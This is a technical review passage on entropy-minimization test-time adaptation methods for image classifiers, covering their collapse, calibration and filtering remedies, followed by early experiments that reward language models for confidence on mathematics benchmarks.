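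Networks without batch normalization avoid this ambiguity. A vision transformer uses layer normalization, which computes the mean and standard deviation within each image during both training and use, so Tent has no batch statistics to replace. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* tested such a transformer on images that arrived one at a time, again at severity 5. Tent raised accuracy from 9.5 to 43.0 percent with Gaussian noise and from 8.2 to 43.9 percent with impulse noise. This is better evidence than the exclusion experiment that entropy minimization can improve a mostly wrong model, because the model was initially wrong on more than 90 percent of all the images and normalization cannot explain the gain.

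Shot noise, a grainy disturbance much like Gaussian noise, had the opposite outcome. The transformer's accuracy fell from 6.8 to 1.6 percent. A minimum starting accuracy between 6.8 and 8.2 percent would not explain all the failures, because accuracy on frost also fell, from 26.5 to 21.1 percent.

### Collapse when images arrive class by class

The experiments so far mostly used shuffled images, so that each batch contained many classes. A camera may instead record one kind of object for a long time. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* simulated the extreme case, in which the images of one class arrive together before the next class begins. The network was a ResNet-50 with group normalization, which also computes its statistics within each image. (Batch statistics would be misleading here, because a batch from a single class makes that class look like the average.)

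Tent lowered the average accuracy over 15 corruptions from 30.6 to 24.7 percent. That average combines nine decreases with six increases, including these:

| Corruption | Source accuracy | Accuracy with Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 33.6 | 2.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Frost | 47.4 | 26.2 |
| Motion blur | 21.3 | 26.9 |
| Pixelation | 28.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 36.3 | 46.1 |

The source model was more accurate on fog than on pixelation, yet Tent reduced its accuracy on fog to almost zero and raised its accuracy on pixelation by 24 points. We therefore cannot predict from source accuracy alone which images Tent will help with.

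A small calculation shows how the order of the images can produce collapse. Suppose a two-class model gives every positive image a logit of 2 and every negative image a logit of −2, so all its predictions are right. Tent can adjust only a bias added to every logit. In a balanced batch, the upward push from the positive images cancels the downward push from the negative ones, and the bias stays at zero. A batch of only positive images raises it. With steps of size 1 on the average entropy, the bias reaches 0.21 after one such batch and 2.03 after sixteen. A negative image that arrives next has a logit of 0.03, so the model classifies it as positive. The entropy gradient now pushes that image's logit up as well, and even a balanced batch can no longer bring the bias back.

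A real network has thousands of scales and shifts instead of one bias, but they also affect every class. As the network starts to favor a few classes, it assigns images from other classes to them, and each further update strengthens those predictions. Accuracy then approaches the share of images that belong to the favored classes. The 2.3 percent for fog probably includes correct predictions from before the collapse, since Tent's accuracy counts predictions from the whole stream.

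Updating on one image at a time may also trigger the failure seen when images are ordered by class. With one image per update, the group-normalized network again averaged 24.7 percent accuracy, and 2.0 percent on fog. In both settings, each update draws on one class, so other classes cannot balance it within the batch.

Mixing all 15 corruptions in one stream produced a different pattern. At severity 3, both networks started with more than half the images right, but the group-normalized network's accuracy fell from 54.0 to 33.1 percent while the transformer's rose from 53.8 to 70.2 percent. At severity 5, the group-normalized network improved slightly, from 30.6 to 34.2 percent, and the transformer fell from 29.9 to 24.1 percent. The published table appears to have its severity headings swapped, because 30.6 and 29.9 are the severity 5 averages elsewhere in the paper.

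Filtering the images reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. When the images came class by class, SAR kept the group-normalized network at 34.9 percent accuracy on fog, but the network fell from 18.7 to 6.6 percent on elastically distorted images. DeYO had the best average, 43.9 percent, but its result on fog was 39.7 percent with a spread of 27.4 points between runs. That spread suggests that some runs recovered and others collapsed, although all began with the same source model and kind of damage.

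### Longer streams and feedback

A single pass through a benchmark can end before the damage appears. Sójka and colleagues repeated the usual test sequences twenty times without resetting the model. They also ran CCC, a continuous stream of 7.5 million corrupted ImageNet images, once. The table gives average accuracy in percent over each entire stream, with a batch size of 64.

| Data | Source | New statistics only | Tent | EATA |
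|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.5 | 79.1 | 20.1 | 61.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 18.0 | 31.4 | 11.1 | 43.3 |
| CCC | 16.8 | 27.3 | 1.2 | 36.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 39.6 | 36.4 | 49.2 |
| DomainNet-126 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 61.9 |

Tent ended far less accurate than the source model on four of the five streams, including the two where the source model was right more than half the time. EATA filters out uncertain and repetitive predictions, and also penalizes parameter changes that move the model away from its source version. It stayed more accurate than the source model throughout, although on CIFAR-10-C it did considerably worse than new statistics alone.

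The CIFAR-10-C result conflicts with other findings. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse in a stream of 256 batches that alternated between six corruptions. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4 percent the first time and 76.4 percent when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. But their stream had about 51,000 images, compared with three million in twenty passes through CIFAR-10-C. Stream length cannot fully explain the difference, because Press and colleagues cite earlier work in which Tent did not degrade even after 100 million CIFAR-10 images. The number of updates per image may also matter. Both 2026 studies used the same learning rate, but Sójka and colleagues made about three times as many updates per image because Guha Majumdar and Saha used batches of 200.

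Sójka and colleagues also ran a comparison that isolates the feedback from a model's own errors. A student copy of the network learns to match a teacher copy's predictions on differently altered versions of an image. Usually the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so the student's mistakes eventually enter its own training signal. They compared this with a teacher whose weights stay fixed.

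After one pass through ImageNet-C, student accuracy was similar with the moving teacher (27.3 percent) and the fixed one (28.8 percent). Averaged over twenty passes, it was 7.9 percent with the moving teacher and 31.3 percent with the fixed one. The fixed teacher also made many mistakes, but they did not compound. Tent resembles the moving teacher because each update changes the model that produces the next set of predictions. However, the experiment used a different loss, so it supports the feedback explanation for Tent only indirectly. Training with the fixed teacher also gave no improvement over the 31.4 percent obtained with new statistics and no training.

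### Weaker source models and milder corruptions

Different corruptions vary both the source model's accuracy and the kind of damage. Sójka and colleagues kept the data the same and weakened the model instead, adding increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to its weights before adapting it. They tested four teacher-student methods on long streams, each with a moving and a fixed teacher. In most cases, weaker models had lower accuracy after adaptation. Fixing the teacher either reduced this sensitivity or left it about the same.

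Sójka and colleagues say that this agrees with *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, a 2023 paper by Zhao and colleagues, which found that adaptation methods depend heavily on the quality of the source model. Neither conclusion implies that adaptation makes weak models worse, since a weak model can improve a great deal and still finish behind a strong one. Noise in the weights also damages the network's features, whereas noise in a photograph leaves the network intact and still able to work well on clean images. The weakened-model test did not include Tent, so it cannot show where pure entropy minimization changes from helping to harming.

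Entropy minimization can even do harm more often when the source model is good. Guha Majumdar and Saha compared Tent with the source model on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, restarting from the source model each time. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average but lowered it in six cases: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. In those cases, the source model already classified about 90 percent or more of the images correctly.

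Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that entropy minimization has little to correct in such cases and may overshoot. In their results, though, most of the harm came from normalization. At the mildest brightness change, recomputing the normalization statistics alone lowered accuracy by 0.79 points and Tent lowered it by 1.14, so the entropy step added only 0.35. Across the benchmark, recomputing the statistics alone reduced accuracy in seven cases and Tent in six. A batch of 200 images gives a noisier estimate of the mean and standard deviation than the whole source set does, and when the shift is tiny, that noise can outweigh the benefit of the correction. These losses are small, far below the collapse on fog, and come from a single source model.

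### Shifts with similar starting accuracy and different outcomes

The WideResNet was 27.1 percent accurate on CIFAR-10-C images with impulse noise at severity 5. New normalization statistics raised its accuracy to 63.7 percent, and Tent raised it to 67.0 percent. Wang and colleagues tested a different kind of shift by training a network on MNIST and adapting it to SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed in the street. Tent lowered that network's accuracy from 28.7 to 20.2 percent. Both tasks have ten classes and the networks started with similar accuracy, so neither factor explains why Tent helped in one case and hurt in the other.

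The type of shift explains the difference better. Impulse noise distorts the network's responses, but the object is still in the picture, and the network has already learned features for recognizing it in clean photographs. Much of the distortion is common to all images, and correcting each channel's mean and spread removes most of it. Entropy minimization then starts from a model that is right nearly two thirds of the time. Street-number images contain colors, backgrounds, typefaces and neighboring digits that never occur in MNIST, so training on MNIST does not push a network to learn features that ignore them. Re-estimating statistics cannot create such features, and Tent's scales and shifts can only adjust existing ones.

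Transfer in the opposite direction, from SVHN to MNIST, supports this interpretation. A network trained on SVHN has learned to recognize digits against varied backgrounds, and it started at 81.8 percent accuracy on MNIST. Updating the normalization statistics raised accuracy to 84.3 percent, while Tent reached 90.0 percent after one pass and 91.8 percent after ten. The entropy step therefore contributed more than normalization did.

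Changes of artistic style fall somewhere between noise and a new kind of scene. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and the DomainNet-126 test goes from photographs to other styles. Sójka and colleagues found that new statistics for each channel's mean and spread raised accuracy by 3.4 points on ImageNet-R and lowered it by 0.3 on DomainNet-126, compared with a gain of 13.4 on ImageNet-C. This adjustment achieves little on drawings because they don't all differ from photographs by the same disturbance. But EATA exceeded new statistics by 9.6 points on ImageNet-R and 7.5 on DomainNet-126, so the source features must still have separated many of the classes. Tent started from the same features and lost most of its accuracy on DomainNet-126, which shows that usable features are not enough if errors can accumulate through the updates.

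Tent failed on street numbers even though the images contained enough information to classify many of them correctly. A method that trained on labeled MNIST digits and unlabeled SVHN images together, with the additional task of predicting the angle and position of image parts, reached 61.3 percent accuracy. It could learn new features for the street images while the MNIST labels kept those features tied to the digits. Tent had only the source model's predictions to start from, and nearly three quarters of those were wrong.

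## Measurements of confidence and correctness during adaptation

Accuracy before and after adaptation doesn't show what happens to individual errors in between. Several studies of image classifiers have tracked confidence and correctness as a model adapts, and each led to a method for keeping the model from reinforcing its errors. Entropy is the same for a confident right answer and a confident wrong one, so such a method needs another source of information.

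### Entropy filters and the errors that pass them

EATA (2022) and SAR (2023) skip predictions with high entropy, which are wrong more often. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen et al.) writes the rule as a set of images S = {x : H(x) < τ}, where H(x) is the entropy of the prediction and τ is a threshold fixed in advance. Only images in S contribute to the update. This removes uncertain errors but keeps confident ones, because the rule depends only on entropy and not on whether a prediction is right.

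The fixed threshold also becomes easier to pass over time. Suppose a two-class filter has an entropy threshold of 0.35, and the model gives a wrong class a probability of 0.85. The entropy is 0.42, so the filter skips the image. But the model uses the same parameters for every image, so updates on the images that pass may raise the wrong class's probability to 0.92. The entropy then falls to 0.28, and the image starts to contribute to updates that reinforce the model's error on it.

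Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, measured how well such thresholds work with Tent, using recall (the share of correct predictions that a filter keeps) and precision (the share of kept predictions that are correct). EATA's threshold and a fixed confidence threshold of 0.9, the best of five they tried, both had high recall and low precision, meaning they kept most of the images whether the predictions were right or wrong. A stricter cutoff may not help either. When Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, let Tent adapt only on a chosen percentage of images with the lowest entropy, accuracy still rose briefly and then fell.

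*SPeaR* (Dip and Etemad, 2026) uses nearly the opposite rule, skipping a batch if its average entropy is below a threshold τ. Dip and Etemad chose this rule because they found that repeatedly minimizing the entropy of confident predictions led to confirmation bias. The method freezes the network and trains a few added scales and shifts. On batches it doesn't skip, the entropy loss is max(0, H̄ − τ), where H̄ is the batch's average entropy, so the push toward confidence stops when the average reaches τ. This limits how far adaptation can entrench an error but doesn't correct it. A confident mistake is also still pushed toward greater confidence if most images in its batch are uncertain.

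Their comparison on CIFAR-10-C shows how much the filters depend on batch size. The figures are percent error at severity 5.

| Method | Batch of 4 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| Tent | 58.3 | 24.3 | 19.5 |
| EATA | 33.2 | 22.1 | 17.8 |
| SAR | 45.4 | 25.2 | 22.3 |
| DeYO | 86.3 | 35.2 | 19.3 |
| SPeaR | 24.7 | 19.2 | 16.9 |

With four images per batch, SAR and DeYO end up worse than the source model despite their filters. The table doesn't show that SPeaR's rule of skipping confident batches is better, because SPeaR also blends source and batch statistics, which matters a great deal with so few images, and penalizes uneven use of the classes. With batches of 256, EATA is within a point of SPeaR even though it selects the confident images that SPeaR avoids.

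### Calibration error under Tent

Calibration error is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It is usually estimated by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging these differences, weighted by the number of predictions. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured calibration error while Tent adapted a model to CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. The error had tripled by the end, and measurements over a sliding window of the stream showed a steady rise.

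The kind of noise stayed the same throughout, so a changing shift cannot explain the rise in calibration error. A model that doesn't adapt can also be badly calibrated. When Nam and colleagues ran a fixed model through 15 corruptions in turn, its calibration error fluctuated widely but was around 20 percent for both the first and the last thousand images. Under Tent, the error kept rising.

Calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. Let q be a model's accuracy and c its average confidence. Even if every correct prediction has a confidence of 1, the wrong predictions must have an average confidence of at least

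(c − q)/(1 − q).

In an invented example, adaptation raises accuracy from 70 to 75 percent and average confidence from 75 to 90 percent. The gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 5 points to 15. Before adaptation, the errors must have an average confidence of at least 17 percent; afterward, the minimum is 60 percent. The model makes fewer errors, but someone who relies on its confidence to catch them is worse off.

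Nam and colleagues replace the model's confidence in its prediction without changing the predicted class. They treat the mean and standard deviation of each channel in an early layer as the image's style, and the remaining normalized pattern as its content. Their method adds random noise to the style, passes several variants through the rest of the network, and uses the share that keep the original predicted class as the new confidence. In a test with 20 variants per image, altering the content instead of the style produced calibration errors more than four times as high. The method reduced calibration error by an average of 13 percentage points across their experiments compared with conventional calibration methods.

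Agreement between variants is good evidence that a prediction is correct only if the model bases its predictions on content. A fully collapsed model gives every variant the same class, so the variants agree perfectly even when the prediction is wrong. Nam and colleagues therefore multiply the score by a weight that lowers it when they suspect collapse, and they note that calibration cannot repair the collapsed model. Spurious backgrounds are a harder case because noise in the channel statistics changes the colors and contrast of a forest but leaves the trees in place. A waterbird that the model classifies by its background could therefore keep the wrong class in every variant.

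### Rising false positives and a conservative objective

Zhang and colleagues tracked accuracy, uncertainty and false positives while Tent adapted to ImageNet-C photographs with simulated snow. A false positive here is a wrong prediction that a confidence test accepts as right. Uncertainty fell quickly from the start. The false positive rate also fell very briefly, then climbed, while accuracy rose and then dropped until the model collapsed. Press and colleagues found the same rise and fall in accuracy on longer runs. The increase in false positives shows that confidence stops being a useful warning of errors at about the time one is most needed.

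Zhang and colleagues locate the problem in the softmax. Its probabilities cover only the known classes and add up to one, so a prediction can become less uncertain only by favoring some class more strongly. Their method, COME, adds a further option that means "I do not know". With logits z₁, …, z_K, it sets α_k = exp(z_k) and S = α₁ + … + α_K, then divides a total of one between a belief b_k in each class and an uncertainty u:

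b_k = (α_k − 1)/S,  u = K/S.

For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the beliefs are 0.58, 0.15 and 0, and the uncertainty is 0.27. COME minimizes the entropy of these four values. The minimum can be full belief in one class, as before, or full uncertainty.

That change alone would achieve little, because a pretrained model usually assigns far more belief to its top class than to uncertainty, and minimizing entropy increases whichever share is already largest. COME is therefore also designed to keep u close to its value in the source model by controlling the length of the logit vector, ‖z‖. No logit can exceed this length, so S is at most K exp(‖z‖) and u is at least exp(−‖z‖). (The bound printed in the paper lacks the exponential, and would require u to be at least 0.90 for the logits 2, 1 and 0.) COME blocks the gradient through the length, so the entropy gradient can turn the vector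 but does not push it to lengthen.

With two classes, a logit vector of length r cannot give either class a probability above sigmoid(√2 r). Logits of 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.73, and changing the vector's direction but not its length can raise that to at most 0.80. Logits of 4 and 0 give 0.98, with a limit above 0.99. So if the length stays the same, COME limits confidence in predictions the source model was unsure about, but puts almost no limit on confidence in the source model's confident mistakes.

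Another weakness of the uncertainty u is that it can change while the class probabilities stay the same. In the example, adding 2 to all three logits reduces u from 0.27 to 0.04. The usual training loss depends only on the class probabilities, so source training does not directly make u meaningful. It may still be informative in practice. On the snow images, COME kept both Tent and SAR stable while accuracy improved, and Zhang and colleagues report improvements of up to 34.5 percent in accuracy and 15.1 percent in the false positive rate across their tests.

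### Nearly equal entropy and unequal accuracy

The accuracy reached by entropy minimization can also vary with the random seed. Shamsi and colleagues used DeYO to adapt a vision transformer to zoom-blurred ImageNet photographs in five runs that differed only in the seed. Accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 percent, but final entropy barely varied, averaging 0.245 with a standard deviation of 0.003.

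Entropy was not a useful guide for choosing among the runs. The run with the lowest entropy, 0.241, had the second-lowest accuracy, 34.6 percent. The most and least accurate runs had nearly the same entropy, 0.247 and 0.249 respectively.

Each run moved the normalization parameters a distance of about 0.92 from the source model, and the endpoints of two runs were on average 0.51 apart, which implies an angle of about 32 degrees between their directions. This moderate difference in direction was enough to change accuracy by as much as 12 points.

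All five runs improved on the source model's 27.1 percent accuracy on this test, so they don't show errors becoming entrenched overall. Zoom blur was also an extreme case for this transformer. On the other 14 corruptions, the standard deviation of DeYO's accuracy was at most 1.7 points, and on 11 of them it was 0.3 or less. Tent, which has no filter, reached 49.1 percent on zoom blur and varied by only 0.3 points. With a group-normalized network, however, large differences between runs occurred on several corruptions and with more than one method. The standard deviation for DeYO was 6.1 points on fog and 4.3 on zoom blur, and for SAR it was 2.8 points on elastically distorted images.

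For the K copies of the normalization parameters that their method adapts together, Shamsi and colleagues minimize the loss

L = (1/K) Σ_i ℓ(X; θ_i) + λΩ,

where ℓ is the entropy loss of copy i on batch X and Ω is lower when the copies differ more. In one version, Ω is minus the average divergence between the copies' predictions, which rewards disagreement. Another makes the copies repel one another in parameter space and also pulls them toward the source model.

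For single images on the same transformer, DeYO alone averaged 60.6 percent accuracy over 15 corruptions. Averaging uncoupled copies gave 62.2 percent, and rewarding disagreement gave 63.4 percent. On zoom blur, the three accuracies were 38.4, 47.2 and 54.8 percent. In both comparisons, simple averaging instead of relying on a single run accounts for a little over half of the gain.

Using several copies of a model helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. When the mix of classes in the stream shifted over time, DeYO reduced a group-normalized network's accuracy on fog from 33.6 to 1.0 percent. Uncoupled copies reached 1.4 percent, which shows that copies of one source model can collapse together. The best diversified version reached 15.8 percent, while SAR, with one copy and an entropy filter, reached 35.3 percent in the same test.

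### Wrong predictions that lose confidence

Lee and colleagues found that when Tent adapted a model, the probability of the class the model had originally predicted mostly fell on wrong samples. They ran Tent through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C fifty times without resetting the model, and compared this probability in the original and adapted models for every image. The number of images on which it fell grew over the rounds, and so did the share of wrong samples among them. This pattern is more complicated than the simplest account of entrenchment, which holds that entropy minimization makes every prediction more confident, including the wrong ones.

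They then tested whether the change in confidence could separate correct predictions from wrong ones, using AUROC. This is the probability, here in percent, that a randomly chosen correct sample has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. After 50 rounds, the adapted model's confidence had an AUROC of 58.29, only slightly better than guessing, while the change in confidence since the original model had an AUROC of 89.42.

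Lee and colleagues explain this by the "wisdom of crowds", meaning the combined effect of all the other images on a prediction through the shared parameters. These effects are the terms K_ij with j ≠ i in the earlier formula for a logit's change, and together they can outweigh the image's effect on its own prediction. If most predictions are right, and the correctly classified images of a class change the parameters in similar ways, those changes do little to reinforce the predictions for images that the model wrongly assigns to that class.

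To check this, they compared gradients between images with the same predicted class. Correctly classified images had gradients that pointed in similar directions. The gradients of misclassified images were less similar to those of the correct ones, even though all the gradients were meant to raise the probability of the same class. This supports the account for CIFAR-10-C, where most predictions were already correct, with 14.5 percent error from new normalization statistics alone.

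The finding concerns confidence in the class that the original model predicted, which the adapted model may no longer predict. It therefore doesn't show that adaptation makes a model less sure of its errors. Suppose the original model gives an image of a dog probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for deer, and the adapted model gives 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The probability of cat has fallen by 0.55, so the image counts as one where confidence fell. But the adapted model now wrongly predicts deer, with more confidence than the original model had in cat.

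This must have happened to some extent in the experiment, because Tent's error rose from 12.6 percent in the first round to 45.8 percent after fifty rounds. Many of the later errors were new, and the adapted model's confidence barely distinguished them from correct predictions. Entropy minimization can lower a model's confidence in its old errors and still leave it with confident errors, so the confidence-drop result is compatible with the rising calibration error under Tent. Lee and colleagues measured confidence in a class fixed beforehand, while Nam and colleagues measured confidence in whatever class the adapted model currently predicts.

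Their remedy keeps a copy of the original model and applies the entropy loss only to images for which the model's confidence in the originally predicted class has not fallen. It also rewards spreading predictions across classes. The table gives percent error after 50 rounds (TinyImageNet-C is a reduced version of ImageNet-C).

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
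| Source model | 18.3 | 46.8 | 76.7 |
| New statistics only | 14.5 | 39.3 | 61.9 |
| Tent | 45.8 | 42.3 | 98.1 |
| EATA | 29.8 | 49.3 | 59.8 |
| Tent with the confidence-drop filter | 14.1 | 38.6 | 60.9 |

The filter prevents Tent from collapsing, but over this many rounds the entropy step improves on new statistics alone by at most one point. That advantage disappeared when Lee and colleagues filled half of each batch with images from classes the model had never learned. On CIFAR-10-C, the error was then 15.8 percent for filtered Tent, 15.7 percent for new statistics alone, and 85.2 percent for Tent without the filter.

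The method also rewards a spread of classes, so the table does not isolate the filter's contribution. A variant whose filter compared logits instead of probabilities gives a better indication. Its error was 33.5 percent on CIFAR-10-C and 72.1 percent on CIFAR-100-C. Logits generally rose for right and wrong samples alike, so the comparison no longer separated them. The filter's choice of images therefore matters a good deal.

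The filter, which accepts images whose confidence rises during adaptation, can help even when most predictions are wrong. It did so on TinyImageNet-C, where updating the normalization statistics alone left 62 percent error. Correct predictions of a class tend to push the model's weights in the same direction, while wrong predictions spread over many classes push them in many directions. Errors with a common cause would be more dangerous. On Waterbirds, a waterbird in a forest shares its background with the many landbirds that the model classifies correctly, so updates from those images would probably raise the model's confidence that the waterbird is a landbird, and the filter would accept the error. Lee and colleagues did not test a deliberately introduced spurious feature. With their filter, one method that updates all the network's weights still had 72.6 percent error on CIFAR-10-C when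 half of each batch came from unknown classes.

### Raising entropy on suspect predictions

Filters leave out suspect images, and a strict filter leaves out nearly everything. Nguyen and colleagues found that DeYO adapts on only about 14 percent of ImageNet-C images, roughly half of those with low entropy. The model had classified only 60 to 70 percent of the selected images correctly. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they give a lower figure, with 28 percent of images selected and 15 percent both selected and correctly classified. (Their chart shows a better ratio for PACS, about 20 percent out of 30.)

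The paper describes the share of correctly classified samples as beneficial updates, but it measures only whether predictions matched the true labels. The condition for a harmful sample does not depend on the true label, so a correct prediction does not guarantee a beneficial update. The figures show that many confident errors pass DeYO's test, but not how many updates improved the model.

The method they propose, DualTTA, combines DeYO's patch shuffling with changes to channel statistics much like those of Nam and colleagues. For each image it measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops under each change. A large drop after shuffling and a small drop after a style change suggest that the prediction depends on the object, and DualTTA lowers the entropy of such predictions. It treats the opposite pattern as a sign of a likely error and raises the entropy. The loss is

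L = Σ α(x) H(x) − λ Σ β(x) H(x),

where the first sum covers the likely correct images, the second covers the likely errors, and the weights α and β are larger for more confident predictions.

On ImageNet-C, DualTTA uses about 27 percent of the images. For about 20 percent of all images, it changes entropy in the right direction, lowering it when the prediction is correct and raising it when the prediction is wrong, compared with 9 percent for DeYO. The second sum in DualTTA's loss, which raises entropy, can undo confidence that adaptation has built up, which a filter cannot do. But with two classes, raising the entropy of a wrong prediction only moves its logit toward zero, so any correction has to come from other images.

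Acting on suspected errors also makes a wrong suspicion more harmful. Shuffling patches of a photograph of corduroy barely affects a prediction based on texture, while changing the contrast may affect it strongly. DualTTA would then treat a correct prediction as a likely error and train the model to be less confident in it, whereas DeYO would only skip the image. Nguyen and colleagues similarly criticize DeYO because patch shuffling can fail to identify unreliable images when predictions depend on texture or fine detail, but their own method also relies on patch shuffling.

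### Buying a few labels

All these methods infer correctness from the model's own outputs, so they cannot determine which of two opposite labelings is correct when the unlabeled data fit both. A single true label may be enough to determine this. In the two-dimensional example of Kumar and colleagues, where the source classifier is wrong on every target input, the true label of one input would show which group is positive.

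*EviATTA* (Chen, George and colleagues, 2026) adapts a Segment Anything Model to medical image segmentation, which assigns a class, such as organ or background, to every pixel. While the model is in use, an expert labels a few pixels in a few images. The model accepts points marked by a user as hints, so each labeled pixel also serves as a hint for the surrounding area.

*EviATTA* divides uncertainty into two parts to choose the pixels. As in COME, the logits give the evidence for each class, which describes a distribution over possible class probabilities. The average entropy of those probabilities is the data uncertainty, which reflects how ambiguous the pixel is. The rest of the total entropy is the distribution uncertainty, which reflects how unfamiliar the input is. For two classes, parameters of 2 and 2 or of 200 and 200 both give an even split and a total entropy of 0.693, but the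 distribution uncertainty is 0.110 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. The method selects the images with the highest average distribution uncertainty, then selects ambiguous pixels far from any confident region for labeling.

Overconfidence can undermine this selection. *EviATTA* warns that ordinary uncertainty scores become unreliable under large shifts, so a method may overlook the samples that most need correction. But its own scores come from the same network. Parameters of 200 and 2 give a distribution uncertainty of only 0.002 whether the favored class is right or wrong, so the method might never send a confidently mislabeled tumor to an expert. The labels also spread partly through self-training, in which the model learns to match its own prediction after an additional hint, but only on pixels where that prediction is more confident than the previous one.

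*EviATTA* describes two methods that need less from annotators: BiTTA, in which a person only marks predictions as right or wrong, and HiATTA, which uses labels for a varied set of low-confidence images to choose the adaptation settings. Both focus human feedback on uncertain predictions, so confident errors are again the most likely to go undetected. Using part of the labeling budget to check randomly chosen confident predictions would be a simple safeguard.

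The following table lists what each remedy adds to entropy and when the addition can mislead.

| Remedy | Information added | Case in which it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Style-based confidence | Predictions after a style change | A cue such as a background survives the change |
| COME | Scale of the original model's logits | The original model was confidently wrong |
| Several adapted copies | Agreement between hypotheses | All copies inherit one error or collapse together |
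| Confidence-drop filter | Original model's predictions | Errors share a cue and support one another |
| DualTTA | Predictions after shuffling and after a style change | Texture determines the label |
| Purchased labels | True answers for a few inputs | Selection passes over confident errors |

Most of these remedies could fail on a picture of a waterbird in a forest. A style change leaves the trees in place, every copy of the model inherits the source model's reliance on them, and pictures of landbirds in forests reinforce the wrong answer. DualTTA would probably ignore the picture, since neither shuffling nor a style change removes the trees. A label would expose the error, but a method that requests labels only when the model is uncertain might never request this one.

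## Experiments that reward language models for confidence

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, it has no fixed list of classes, but it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and those probabilities have an entropy. Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on mathematics and science problems without using the true answers, rewarding the models instead for low entropy or for giving the same answer repeatedly. The early gains can be large, but long training runs usually end in collapse. In one experiment, however, a model improved on new problems after training almost entirely on its own wrong answers.

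### How confidence becomes a reward

Tent lowers entropy by direct gradient steps, but the language-model experiments mostly use reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same problem, and each receives a score called the reward. The training algorithm then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In standard training on mathematics, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An intrinsic reward comes from the model's own confidence or from agreement among its responses.

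*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five intrinsic rewards. In the formulas below, a response y has T tokens, p_t is the model's distribution for token t, y_t is the token it chose, and U is the uniform distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ_t H(p_t) |
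| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σ_t log p_t(y_t) |
| Probability | Π_t p_t(y_t) |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t) |
| Majority voting | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among the responses, otherwise 0 |

Despite its name, trajectory-level entropy is the average log-probability of the tokens the model chose. Token-level entropy does not depend on that choice. If two tokens have probabilities 0.98 and 0.02, the entropy at that position is 0.098 whichever one the model writes, so a response can receive a high reward even if it contains an improbable token.

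### Gains from an entropy reward

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use token-level entropy in a method called RENT. They trained six instruction-tuned models on five benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH500, AMC and AIME contain competition mathematics, and GPQA contains doctoral-level science questions. Except on GSM8K, they trained and tested each model on the same problems, without showing it the answers. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

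Some of that gain could come from learning to put the answer in the required format, so Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained with a reward for correct formatting alone. They tested other rewards on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including a reward that was randomly 0 or 1. The table gives that model's accuracy in percent.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
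| No further training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Correct format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Majority voting | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Token-level entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

Random rewards raised the average by 2.6 points, about a third of RENT's gain, so comparing RENT only with the untrained model overstates what confidence contributes. But RENT beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations, so confidence seems to add something. RENT's lead over majority voting comes entirely from AIME, which has only 30 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods have almost equal averages.

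Other work supports the early gains. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of entropy minimization in the later training of language models, and notes that earlier research on training with a single example found that optimizing the entropy loss alone could significantly improve reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still considers it unsettled when label-free training works, partly because gains can also come from spurious rewards or from benchmark problems the model has already seen.

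*No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that intrinsic rewards help base models (those without instruction tuning) early in training but do little for instruction-tuned models. This seems to conflict with RENT, which improved six instruction-tuned models. The conflict is smaller on GSM8K, the only benchmark where Prabhudesai and colleagues used separate test problems. Five of their six models gained at most 1.1 points there, although some had little room to improve.

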